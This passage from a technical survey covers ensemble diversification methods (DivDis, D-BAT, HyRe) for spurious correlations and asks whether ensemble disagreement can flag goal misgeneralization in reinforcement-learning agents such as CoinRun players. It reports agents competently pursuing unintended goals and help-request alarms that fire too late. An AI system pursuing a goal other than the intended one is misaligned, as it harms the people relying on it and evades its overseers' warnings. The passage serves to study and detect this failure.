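Here $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share of the pool that head $i$ labels $a$ and head $j$ labels $b$, while $p_i(a)$ and $p_j(b)$ are the heads' separate label frequencies. DivDis computes mutual information over the whole pool, whereas BALD computes it from members' probabilities for a single input. In DivDis, it measures how much information one head's labels give about the other's, and it is zero when the labels are statistically independent.

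Suppose the pool has 25 images each of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and the first head classifies by shape. The table shows four possibilities for the second head.

| Second head | Disagreement with the first | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies by shape | 0% | 1 |
| Gives the opposite of the first head's label | 100% | 1 |
| Classifies by background | 50% | 0 |
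| Always answers "cow" | 50% | 0 |

A loss that only rewarded disagreement would favour a head that reverses every label the first head gives. This head disagrees on every picture but still relies on shape, so it adds no new rule. Mutual information penalizes it as much as an exact copy, because its labels can be predicted perfectly from the first head's, but does not penalize a head that uses the background.

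The last row shows why the objective needs its third term. A head that predicts "cow" for every input in the pool is statistically independent of every other head, because its prediction never varies. The third term penalizes such a head through $R_i$, the KL divergence between head $i$'s label frequencies on the pool and a chosen distribution, usually the label frequencies in the training data. If the chosen distribution is half cows and half camels, the penalty is 1 bit.

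In a two-dimensional test, the heads first learned similar rules as they fitted the labelled data, then learned different ones. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as usual because it processes both a labelled batch and an unlabelled one.

This produces a set of candidate rules, and nothing in the training data shows which is right. Lee and colleagues choose one by labelling a few inputs from the pool. They rank the unlabelled inputs by the total distance between the heads' predictions, request labels for the highest-ranked inputs, and keep the head that gets the most of these right. In the animal example, one labelled picture of a cow on sand would be enough. On MNIST-CIFAR, the method picked the better of two heads after a single label, while choosing images at random took about 32 labels.

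They also derive how many random labels guarantee a good choice. If the best head's error rate is lower than the next best's by $\Delta$, then

$$m = \frac{2\left(\log 2N - \log\delta\right)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels are enough to pick the best of $N$ heads with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For two heads whose error rates differ by 0.5, 36 labels give 95% certainty. If the gap is 0.1, the guarantee needs 877. Labels are cheap, in other words, when the heads have learned very different rules.

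An engineer can sometimes choose between heads without labels from the target distribution, by using software that highlights the parts of an image behind each head's prediction. On MNIST-CIFAR, the highlighting showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, even on a training image that both classified correctly.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

The main test of DivDis used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. Of the 4,795 original training images, Lee and colleagues removed the 240 that show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so the background predicted the label perfectly in the rest. The unlabelled pool still contained all four combinations of bird and background. The researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination the model handles worst.

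| Method, with two heads or members | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based diversification (Teney and colleagues) | 33.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble with head selection | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. Adding the selection step to an ordinary ensemble gained only 1.2 points, because neither member did well on the rare combinations and the step can only choose among rules the members have learned. Almost all of DivDis's advantage therefore came from the training stage. But DivDis also had more information, because it trained on the pool, which shows birds on both backgrounds, and the ordinary ensemble did not. Without the term against degenerate heads, DivDis scored 77.5%.

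DivDis had weaker results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. On the standard version, where hair colour is the label and gender is a misleading clue, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. JTT, which gives extra weight to training examples that a first network got wrong, scored 81.1%. It reached that score only when the researchers tuned its settings with labels that identified the groups. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%. The standard training set also contains examples that break the misleading correlation, and reweighting can exploit these.

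Lee and colleagues removed such examples from CelebA and tested DivDis on four pairs of attributes. Its worst-group accuracy ranged from 67% to 86%, and was the highest of the methods compared on three pairs. On the fourth, where the label was wavy hair and the misleading clue was high cheekbones, DivDis scored 67.1%, while a method that minimizes the worst group's loss scored 83.7%.

Two medical tests used correlations that occurred naturally in the data. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. In the second test, on chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain instead. DivDis slightly raised the area under the curve, from 0.717 to 0.737, for patients without a drain, for whom the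 diagnosis matters most, and barely changed it for the rest.

### D-BAT and gradient-based diversification

Pagliardini and colleagues developed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) at about the same time. It trains separate networks one after another. The first trains as usual. The second minimizes its loss on the labelled data plus $\alpha$ times an agreement penalty on the unlabelled pool. For two classes, the penalty on an input $x$ is

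$$\mathcal{A}_x(h_1,h_2) = -\log\left(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\right),$$

where $p_1(c)$ and $p_2(c)$ are the probabilities that the models $h_1$ and $h_2$ give to class $c$. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels, one drawn from each model's prediction, would differ. Suppose the first network gives "camel" a probability of 0.95 for a cow on a beach. The penalty is 2.35 nats if the second network also outputs 0.95, 0.69 if it outputs 0.5, and 0.10 if it outputs 0.05. Unlike the mutual information in DivDis, this penalty is lowest when the two models contradict each other everywhere in the pool.

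The justification comes from a worst-case argument. Assume that at least one function fits both the training data and the target data. This function is one of the many that fit the training data, so the first model's error on the target data cannot exceed its disagreement with the most different function that does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(h_1, h_{\text{ood}}) \le \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{H}_t^{*}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(h_1,h_2).$$

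Here $h_{\text{ood}}$ is the true labelling of the target data and $\mathcal{H}_t^*$ is the set of functions with the lowest training loss. The second D-BAT network is trained to find that maximum, and its disagreement with the first network estimates how wrong the first might be. If training doesn't find the maximum, the estimate can be too low. If the networks are flexible enough to label the pool in any way, the maximum is total disagreement, which is a valid bound on the error but gives no information about it.

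Pagliardini and colleagues first tried training both networks together, but this was unstable. After training, one can average the networks' predictions, which spreads probability evenly where they disagree, or use labelled examples to choose one network.

An earlier method, introduced by Teney and colleagues in 2021, trains many models and penalizes pairs whose gradients point in similar directions at the training examples. A gradient shows which features would change a prediction, so dissimilar gradients suggest that the models rely on different features. The method needs no unlabelled pool, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the target data will look like. But Pagliardini and colleagues object that it relies on features from a fixed, pretrained encoder. If simplicity bias has led the encoder to discard a feature, the penalty cannot recover it.

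Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with Teney and colleagues' gradient method on images made of four tiles, each from a different dataset and each sufficient to predict the label. At the original low resolution, DivDis with four heads did about as well as the gradient method with up to 16 separate models. When Lee and colleagues doubled the resolution, their version of the gradient method learned only the digit tile. DivDis learned three of the tiles to some degree, but its best head for the fourth, from CIFAR-10, was right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

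### What each loss assumes about the unlabelled data

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that DivDis and D-BAT each depend on a particular kind of pool of unlabelled data, a problem that can be shown with a two-dimensional example.

Each input is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ in a square, with both coordinates between $-1$ and 1. The true label is 1 when $x_1 > 0$ and 0 otherwise. The training data cover only the upper-left quarter, where every label is 0, and the lower-right quarter, where every label is 1. A false rule that outputs 1 when $x_2 < 0$ therefore also fits the training data perfectly. Suppose the first model has learned the false rule. The second model's decision boundary is also a straight line through the center of the square, and its angle depends on where the unlabelled points lie.

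In the first case, the unlabelled points lie only in the upper-right and lower-left quarters, where the true and false rules always give different labels. D-BAT's loss is lowest when the second model disagrees with the first at every unlabelled point. The true rule is the only line that does this and still fits the training data, so D-BAT learns it. The DivDis loss is lowest when the two models disagree on half of the unlabelled points, which gives the diagonal rule that outputs 1 when $x_1 > x_2$. This rule fits the training data but mislabels half of each unfamiliar quarter, so its accuracy over the whole square is 75%.

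In the second case, the unlabelled points cover all four quarters evenly. The true and false rules now disagree on half of them, so DivDis finds the true rule. D-BAT still penalises agreement everywhere, including the two quarters where the false rule gives correct labels. With a strong enough penalty, the second model becomes the reverse of the first and outputs 1 when $x_2 > 0$. It gets all the training data wrong and is right on only half of the square.

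In intermediate cases, DivDis gives a line between the diagonal and the true boundary. For example, if the true and false rules agree on a quarter of the pool, the line's accuracy over the square is 83%.

Benoit and colleagues define the spurious ratio as the share of inputs on which the false rule gives the right label. D-BAT works best when this ratio is 0 in the pool, and DivDis when it is 0.5. A version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence, as D-BAT does, also worked best at 0.5, so the difference between the methods comes from their losses. On MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the ratio moved away from each method's best value, and changing the weight of the diversity term did not solve this. As the ratio approached 1, the accuracy of both methods fell to chance, because the pool no longer contained examples that distinguish the rules.

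The effect was much smaller on CelebA photographs, where gender perfectly predicted hair colour in the training data. D-BAT's average accuracy was 84.6% at a ratio of 0 and 82.8% at 0.5, while the sequential version of DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1%. Each method did better at its predicted ratio, but by less than two points. At a ratio of 1, D-BAT fell to 74.6% and DivDis to 73.2%. A realistic pool probably doesn't need as precise a ratio as the MNIST-CIFAR result suggests, but it clearly needs some examples that break the correlation.

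To set the ratio in advance, an engineer would have to know which rule is false, and someone who knows that could often fix the training data directly. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio and mixing the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio.

### Why diversity is not enough

Benoit and colleagues also prove that a set of functions can be as diverse as these methods require and still be useless. Suppose the pool has two pictures, both of cows, and three heads label them cow and camel, camel and cow, and camel and camel. Each pair of heads agrees on at most one picture, as required, but no head labels more than one correctly. Their proof extends this to larger pools using a construction from coding theory. For $n$ inputs with two possible labels, there can be up to $2n-1$ functions where each pair agrees on at most half the pool and no function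 is more accurate than chance.

A flexible network can fit the training data and label the pool in almost any way, so diversity-seeking training relies on the architecture and pretraining to make some rules much easier to learn than others. It has to overcome this simplicity bias enough to find a second rule that differs from the first, but it also needs the bias to keep that rule simple enough to be meaningful.

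The choice of pretrained network matters a great deal. On Waterbirds with a complete correlation, and on a dataset of household objects, the best network beat the next best by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which would do well. With its second-best network, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% on Waterbirds, even though Benoit and colleagues always counted the better of its two heads. Lee and colleagues had reported 82.4% on the same kind of test, so their result depends heavily on the network they used.

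The best choice of network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built training sets from CIFAR-10 in which two false rules matched the true labels, one easy for a simple fully connected network to learn and the other easy for a convolutional network. They then changed only the unlabelled data. When its true labels always contradicted the rule that suited the fully connected network, D-BAT scored 89.2% with that network and 56.7% with the convolutional one. When the true labels contradicted the other rule instead, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%.

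Training more models may not remove the need for these choices. Going from two hypotheses to five brought no meaningful improvement on Waterbirds or the household objects, and DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads. Lee and colleagues did find a benefit on their four-tile images, where going from two heads to four raised accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%. Those images were designed to have four separate rules, whereas ordinary photographs may have no other easily learned rule for the extra heads to find.

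### When a diversity penalty makes the members worse

DivDis and D-BAT apply their diversity terms to unlabelled inputs, where the right answer is in doubt. Older methods such as negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao proposed in 1999, penalize similar predictions on the training examples. This penalty works against the ordinary loss. If every member gives the right label a probability of 0.99, their predictions can't differ much unless some members lower that probability.

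Abe, Buchanan and others studied this conflict in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), using nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers. Encouraging diversity could help ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, and discouraging it in large networks often did little damage. Small networks make enough mistakes that an ensemble benefits when its members make different ones, whereas large networks already fit most examples and have less to gain.

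Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report a similar result for language models. Training an ensemble with a diversity penalty increased its spread at every model size, but it also raised the members' own losses, which largely cancelled the benefit of combining them. An ensemble's loss is its members' average loss minus the spread. For example, if the average loss is 0.80 and the spread is 0.02, the ensemble's loss is 0.78. A penalty that raises the average loss to 0.82 and the spread to 0.04 leaves the ensemble's loss at 0.78.

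The ensemble's members in this example disagree twice as much but have learned nothing more. A larger share of the ensemble's error now shows up as disagreement, which would look like progress to anyone who measured only disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the penalty is pointless. That is fair for an ensemble meant to predict text from the training distribution, but it doesn't settle whether disagreement on unfamiliar inputs is worth some loss of accuracy.

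### Diversification on ImageNet and selection during use

DivDis and D-BAT need an unlabelled pool that differs from the training data in the right way, and large datasets rarely come with one. The usual diversity term also compares every pair of models, or 1,225 pairs for an ensemble of 50. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) replaces the pool with hard training examples and compares one random pair of models per batch.

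The penalty for agreement is D-BAT's, multiplied by a weight for each training example:

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on example $n$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss in the batch. Within a batch, examples with a higher loss get more weight. The weights also grow as training proceeds. An example with twice the average loss has a weight of 1 when the average is 2, and a weight of 4 when the average has fallen to 0.5. This delays the push for disagreement until the ensemble is good enough to tell which examples are hard.

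They tested the method on ImageNet with a large pretrained network, training only its last two layers. Averaging five members gave 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, compared with 46.3% for five members trained from different seeds. With 50 members, the figures were 53.8% and 45.8%, though accuracy on ordinary images fell from 85.5% to 83.6%. But the best of the five members was no better than the best member of an ensemble trained with varied settings. The gain came from averaging, and there is little sign that any member found a better rule. All members shared the frozen early layers, so the objection to fixed encoders also applies here.

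Rubinstein and colleagues also propose a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. For each class, they take the highest probability that any member gives it, then add these up:

$$\sum_c \max_m p_m(c).$$

They also divide the sum by the number of classes, which doesn't change the ranking. If all members are certain, the sum is the number of different labels they give. The sum is 1.9 for two members that give "cow" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and 1 for two that both give it 0.5, so ambiguity alone does not raise it.

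The next table shows how well several scores separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from slightly distorted ones, badly distorted ones, and photographs of plants outside ImageNet's classes. All values are AUROCs for ensembles of five models.

| Ensemble and score | Slight distortion | Severe distortion | New species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, averaged confidence | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 |
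| Different seeds, diversity score | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 |
| D-BAT penalty on ImageNet-R, diversity score | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 |
| Hard training examples, diversity score | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 |

The diversity score worked badly for the ensemble trained only with different seeds, whose members nearly always gave the same label. Training for disagreement made the score useful. For new species, however, D-BAT's penalty and the plain averaged confidence of the seed ensemble both did almost as well as the new method. Mutual information, the standard measure of disagreement, reached only 0.586 on new species for an ensemble trained with the new method, so a diverse ensemble evidently also needs a suitable score.

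Yoonho Lee, Chelsea Finn and others proposed another response in 2024, called hypothesis reweighting or HyRe. It postpones the choice between heads until somebody uses the model. One network with many heads is trained once, and a few labelled examples from the new setting then determine how much each head counts. If $\ell_m$ is the total logarithmic loss of head $m$ on these examples, its weight is

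$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\ell_m}}{\sum_k e^{-\ell_k}}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with equal starting weights. If one head gives each of three correct labels a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.5, their weights become 85% and 15%. DivDis would discard the worse head, while HyRe keeps it so that later examples can raise its weight. The same network can also serve users who want different things, since each set of examples produces its own weights. Reweighting can't produce a rule that no head has learned.

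### Which inputs get flagged

A diversified ensemble flags inputs on which its heads' rules conflict, such as a cow on a beach if one head uses shape and another uses background. The heads will still agree when both clues point to the same wrong answer, as with a camel-shaped rock formation in a desert. If the pool contains animals on unusual backgrounds but no drawings of animals, training has not pushed the heads to disagree about drawings.

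The same training can produce many false alarms, particularly when the pool resembles ordinary use. Suppose the pool consists of 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass. The shape and background rules disagree on only 10 of the 100 pictures. The mutual information between them is therefore 0.53 bits, so the DivDis loss penalizes the pair of rules that one would want. If a second head labels half the pool as cows, the penalty disappears only when it disagrees with the shape head on 50 pictures, at least 40 of which would show animals in their usual surroundings. D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the models disagree on all 100. The loss on the labelled data limits these disagreements, since the 90 ordinary pictures look like training examples. How much it limits them depends on the weights in the objective.

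In Rubinstein and colleagues' experiments, the ensemble that best detected distorted images also gave five different labels to virtually every ordinary ImageNet photograph, and its accuracy on those photographs was 1.0%. Its AUROC was still good because its average diversity score was slightly higher for distorted photographs (4.16 for slight distortion and 4.46 for severe) than for ordinary ones (3.98). A system that asked for human review whenever two members disagreed would send almost every photograph to the reviewer. The ensemble that best detected new species kept an accuracy of 82.9%, which is much more acceptable.

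Ensemble members can also disagree about an out-of-distribution input that the ensemble as a whole classifies correctly. Rubinstein and colleagues examined the five images that caused the most disagreement in ImageNet-R, a dataset of drawings and other renditions, and the ensemble had classified all five correctly. One was officially labeled "cowboy hat", but some members answered "comic book", which also fits the picture. A detector of out-of-distribution inputs should flag these images, but as warnings of error, all five were false alarms. Training on hard examples may encourage such cases, since some examples are hard only because two labels fit them.

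Labels can also make disagreement a misleading warning. Before anyone has labelled a waterbird on land, disagreement between a head that uses the bird and one that uses the background reflects real ignorance about the task. Once a few labels have shown that the bird determines the answer, the rejected background head will still disagree about every waterbird on land, but that disagreement no longer indicates whether the chosen head is right. An engineer who keeps using disagreement as a warning therefore needs to drop or downweight the rejected head. The same problem arises for agents with competing hypotheses about their goal, as in the video game CoinRun, except that an agent may have to act before anyone can supply a label.

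## Whether disagreement can reveal goal misgeneralization

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is normally at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that runs to the right and ignores the coin. This is underspecification, as with the cows and camels, except that the competing rules are now goals.

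Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It can occur even if the agent received correct feedback throughout training. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert visits them in the right order, and the agent learns to follow the expert. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it too.

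An agent whose capabilities fail in a new setting gets stuck or acts at random. Better training can fix this and still make goal misgeneralization worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model makes the agent more competent, so if its goal is wrong, it gets better at reaching the wrong goal.

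### CoinRun and other demonstrations

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated CoinRun levels with the coin at the right end. They then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This behaviour was consistent across several random seeds.

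When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often in the tests. An engineer who knows which goals the training levels fail to distinguish can add levels by hand that distinguish them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies minimax-regret training, which aims to find such levels automatically. Disagreement would be most useful as an alarm for ambiguities that neither approach removed.

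Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going there after the cheese had moved. Other agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since the training rewards fit "go to yellow things" as well as "go to lines".

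The two goals don't have to match perfectly in training. In another game, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though they needed only half of them.

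Even a single agent can learn two different wrong goals. The agents in these experiments have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. In CoinRun, the actor learned to move right, but the critic learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest there, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall.

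To separate a wrong goal from mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $R$ ranges over possible goals, $d$ ranges over fixed rules that turn an observation into an action without any goal, and $\eta$ is the prior probability of each. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the goals than under the rules, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. In a test on scripted paths in a small grid, paths that led to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goals and 30 under the rules, so the goals explained them much better. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, so the rules explained them slightly better. The calculation quickly becomes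 infeasible in larger environments.

### What a working alarm needs

Five agents could be trained on ordinary CoinRun with different random seeds. One could then play a level with the coin in the middle while, at every step, a program compares the actions all five would choose.

If all five have learned to go right, the program raises no alarm at the coin. They all choose to keep moving right, and the player runs past. This is a shared error about a goal. To avoid it, at least one member has to learn a different goal from the rest. Let $p$ be the chance that a training run learns to go right, and suppose that every other run learns to go for the coin. The chance that at least one of $M$ independent runs goes for the coin is

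$$1-p^M.$$

If each agent independently learns a particular goal with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of five agents learns a different goal is 97% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 5% when $p$ is 0.99. At 0.99, raising the chance to 95% would take 299 agents. Adding agents is therefore reasonable only if training does not strongly favor one goal.

An ensemble member can respond to the coin only if its internal features represent the coin. An agent that has learned to go right may have learned to ignore the coin's pixels, because they never helped it earn more reward than the wall's position did. This is harmless in an ensemble where another member goes for the coin, since their actions will differ anyway, but it is a serious problem for any alarm that relies on one agent's own features.

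The program also has to measure disagreement about goals, and disagreement about actions is a poor substitute. On flat ground, running and jumping may be equally good ways to move right. If one agent jumps with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, though both may have the same goal. Conversely, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that goes right will agree almost perfectly until they reach the coin, because it lies to their right.

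It would be better to compare where the agents are trying to end up. One could use the calculation of Langosco and colleagues to infer a probability for every possible goal from each agent's path, then compare the results across agents, but this is infeasible in a game like CoinRun. Comparing the agents' critics is much easier, but the critics' estimates can differ for reasons unrelated to goals, such as how often each agent falls into a pit. The permeable-wall test also shows that a critic can favour a different goal from the one the actor pursues.

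Finally, disagreement has to appear early enough to prevent the harm. The five agents that go right might well disagree at the far wall. In training, every successful level ended there when the agent touched the coin, so the agents had little experience of standing at the wall with no coin in reach, and their behaviour there may depend on their random starting weights. By then the player has already passed the coin. It can turn back in CoinRun, but an agent that controls physical equipment or money may be unable to undo what it has done.

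### Do different training runs learn different goals?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely how goals can be indistinguishable in training. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same best policies (rules for choosing actions) under every training distribution. Ordinary CoinRun is ambiguous in this sense between reaching the coin and reaching the right end of the level.

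Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in such an environment, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof assumes that the wrong goal leads to very poor results in at least one new situation. More training of the same kind would not help, because all of these agents already perform optimally in training. Young's example with two input regions has the same structure.

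The theorem shows that a wrong goal is possible but not how likely it is, which matters a great deal for an ensemble. If training produced each of the two goals half the time, five agents would almost certainly include both. But real training has a simplicity bias, and Langosco and colleagues saw agents trained with several seeds generalize in the same wrong way. Their results suggest that the probability $p$ of learning the wrong goal is high in CoinRun, although they did not publish how many runs learned each goal.

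*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how an agent's training history shapes its goals. Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most agents then had a second stage of training, usually with a different object. They trained 108 agents this way, and another 190 with a distractor object in some mazes. They tested every agent in mazes with two objects, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

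The training rewards didn't determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the choices were orderly. Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of an agent's pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. After training on a second goal, agents kept some of their preference for the features of the first.

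To predict these preferences from the training history, Brown and Young built a simple model. A vector $\phi$ lists an object's features as ones and zeros, $w$ holds ten hidden values, and a matrix $S$ determines how much each feature counts and how training on one feature affects others. The object's value to the agent is $\phi \cdot Sw$. If training on a goal object with features $\phi_g$ runs to completion, it changes the hidden values to

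$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi_g,$$

where $1/\tau$ is the value that the goal object ends up with (this $\tau$ is a fitted constant, not a path). Training on one object therefore also changes the value of other objects that share its features. With the fitted numbers, the formula predicts that an agent trained only to reach a red cross will choose a blue cross over a red ring about 87% of the time when it reaches either.

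Each agent had only one random seed, so the study doesn't directly measure how much goals vary between seeds, but its results give a rough upper limit. Prediction error was 0.368 for a guess that gave every outcome equal odds, 0.153 for the model on training histories it had not seen, and 0.092 for scores fitted to each agent's own choices. Training history alone therefore accounts for about 78% of the possible improvement. Differences between seeds can account for at most the other 22% or so, and some of that must come from simplifications in the model.

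This suggests that changing the seed affects an agent's goals much less than changing its training history, at least in these mazes. An ensemble would therefore be more likely to contain agents with different goals if they had trained on different tasks. Changing only the order of the tasks would probably add little, because a version of the model that ignored the order was almost as accurate (0.155). Even agents trained on different tasks might disagree about colours and shapes but all make the one mistake that matters.

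Agents favoured shape over colour in Brown and Young's mazes, but colour over shape when Langosco and colleagues offered them a yellow gem and a red line. Which feature agents will favour is hard to predict. But in both studies they strongly favoured one even though the rewards did not, which makes disagreement less likely in an ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds.

### An agent that asks for help

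Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent's own uncertainty could warn of goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. They tested one agent, trained with the coin at the right end of the level, on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever its uncertainty exceeded a threshold, a second agent chose the action instead. The second agent had trained with randomly placed coins and stood in for a human supervisor.

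In one set of tests, Trinh and colleagues had the agent ask for help based on the probabilities it gave to its possible actions. They tried five versions of this signal, including the entropy of the probabilities and the probability of the most likely action, and set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour on ordinary levels. A threshold exceeded on 20% of ordinary steps also led the agent to ask for help on about 20% of steps in the new levels. The agent was evidently no less sure of its actions overall after the coin had moved.

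All five versions got the coin more often than the agent did without help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent asked for help mostly at the far wall, after passing the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. This is what one would expect from an agent that has learned to go right. The coin doesn't make it uncertain, since moving right is still the best action for its goal, but at the wall it has no clear action left.

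Trinh and colleagues then looked for unusual observations instead of uncertain actions. They used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to one point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. On raw images, the detector did barely better than the signals based on actions, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal features. With these, the agent made requests throughout the level, but the researchers found no link between the requests and the coin.

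They also compared every method with an agent that asked for help at random. At the same rate of requests, random asking did significantly better than the action-based signals and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the supervisor often takes over before the agent has passed the coin. An improvement over the unaided agent is weak evidence that a signal identifies when the agent needs help, because handing over control at random also improves results.

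Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies, on the test levels themselves, to decide when the supervisor should take over. This would be cheating in a real application, but it shows how much better the requests for help could be timed using the same inputs. Both policies did far better than all the other methods. The policy that saw the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the first agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, and it tended to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

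Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not seem to represent the coin at all. That fits the earlier finding that the coin had no discernible effect on the critic. But the evidence is indirect, because a policy trained for reward may rely on ledges as a good enough clue and leave information about the coin unused. A more direct test would train a classifier to detect the coin from the features. The network's earlier layers could also represent the coin, with that information lost before the layer that Trinh and colleagues used for their detector.

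The study doesn't settle whether an ensemble would help, because its signals come from a single agent and can't show whether a second training run would have learned to go for the coin. If every run learns to ignore the coin, an ensemble will have the same problem as this agent, and its members will probably not disagree until they reach the wall, which is too late.

### Ensembles that predict falls into lava

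A direct test would be to train several agents on ordinary CoinRun, move the coin, and measure whether their disagreement rises before they pass it. There may be no published experiment of this kind. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) came fairly close in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, which used ensembles of agents to avoid accidents on unfamiliar levels.

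Kenton and colleagues began with small grids that contained a goal, some walls and one square of lava. Agents that performed perfectly on their training grids walked into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids. The researchers then trained nine agents with different starting weights, averaged their estimates of how good each action was, and took the action with the highest average. This significantly reduced the number of accidents. In one position, one of the nine agents rated a move into the lava highest, but the average across all nine favored a different move.

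Averaging did not significantly reduce accidents in a simplified version of CoinRun where lava was the only danger. Kenton and colleagues trained groups of five agents on 10 to 200 levels and combined their actions by majority vote or averaging. Their research group, OATML, suspects in a summary of the work that a combined policy acts incoherently from one step to the next. A jump takes about five steps to land, and the agent can't change course in mid-air, so it may fall into the lava if different members decide successive steps.

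Disagreement was still useful as a warning. Kenton and colleagues computed a score from the five critics' estimates of future reward,

$$U=\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the estimates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. They used the score to predict whether the agent was about to fall into lava. For agents trained on 10 levels, including $\sigma$ improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or after training on more levels. One step before the fall, the agent is usually in mid-air already, so the alarm would often come too late to help.

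These were failures of capability. The test levels came from the same distribution as the training levels, with the coin still on the right, so an agent that went for the coin would have looked the same as one that just went right. The agents disagreed because they had seen too few levels to judge the dangers reliably. More training reduces this kind of disagreement, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity about the goal, because the coin is at the right end of every ordinary level. The members of a highly trained ensemble could therefore agree about the lava while all pursuing the wrong goal.

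### Learning two rewards from the same levels

One way to get disagreement about goals is to train for it, as DivDis does for classifiers. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a paper named after the game, applied this idea to reward functions, which score how well a situation fulfils a goal. Its method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), compares labelled situations from ordinary levels with unlabelled ones from the test levels.

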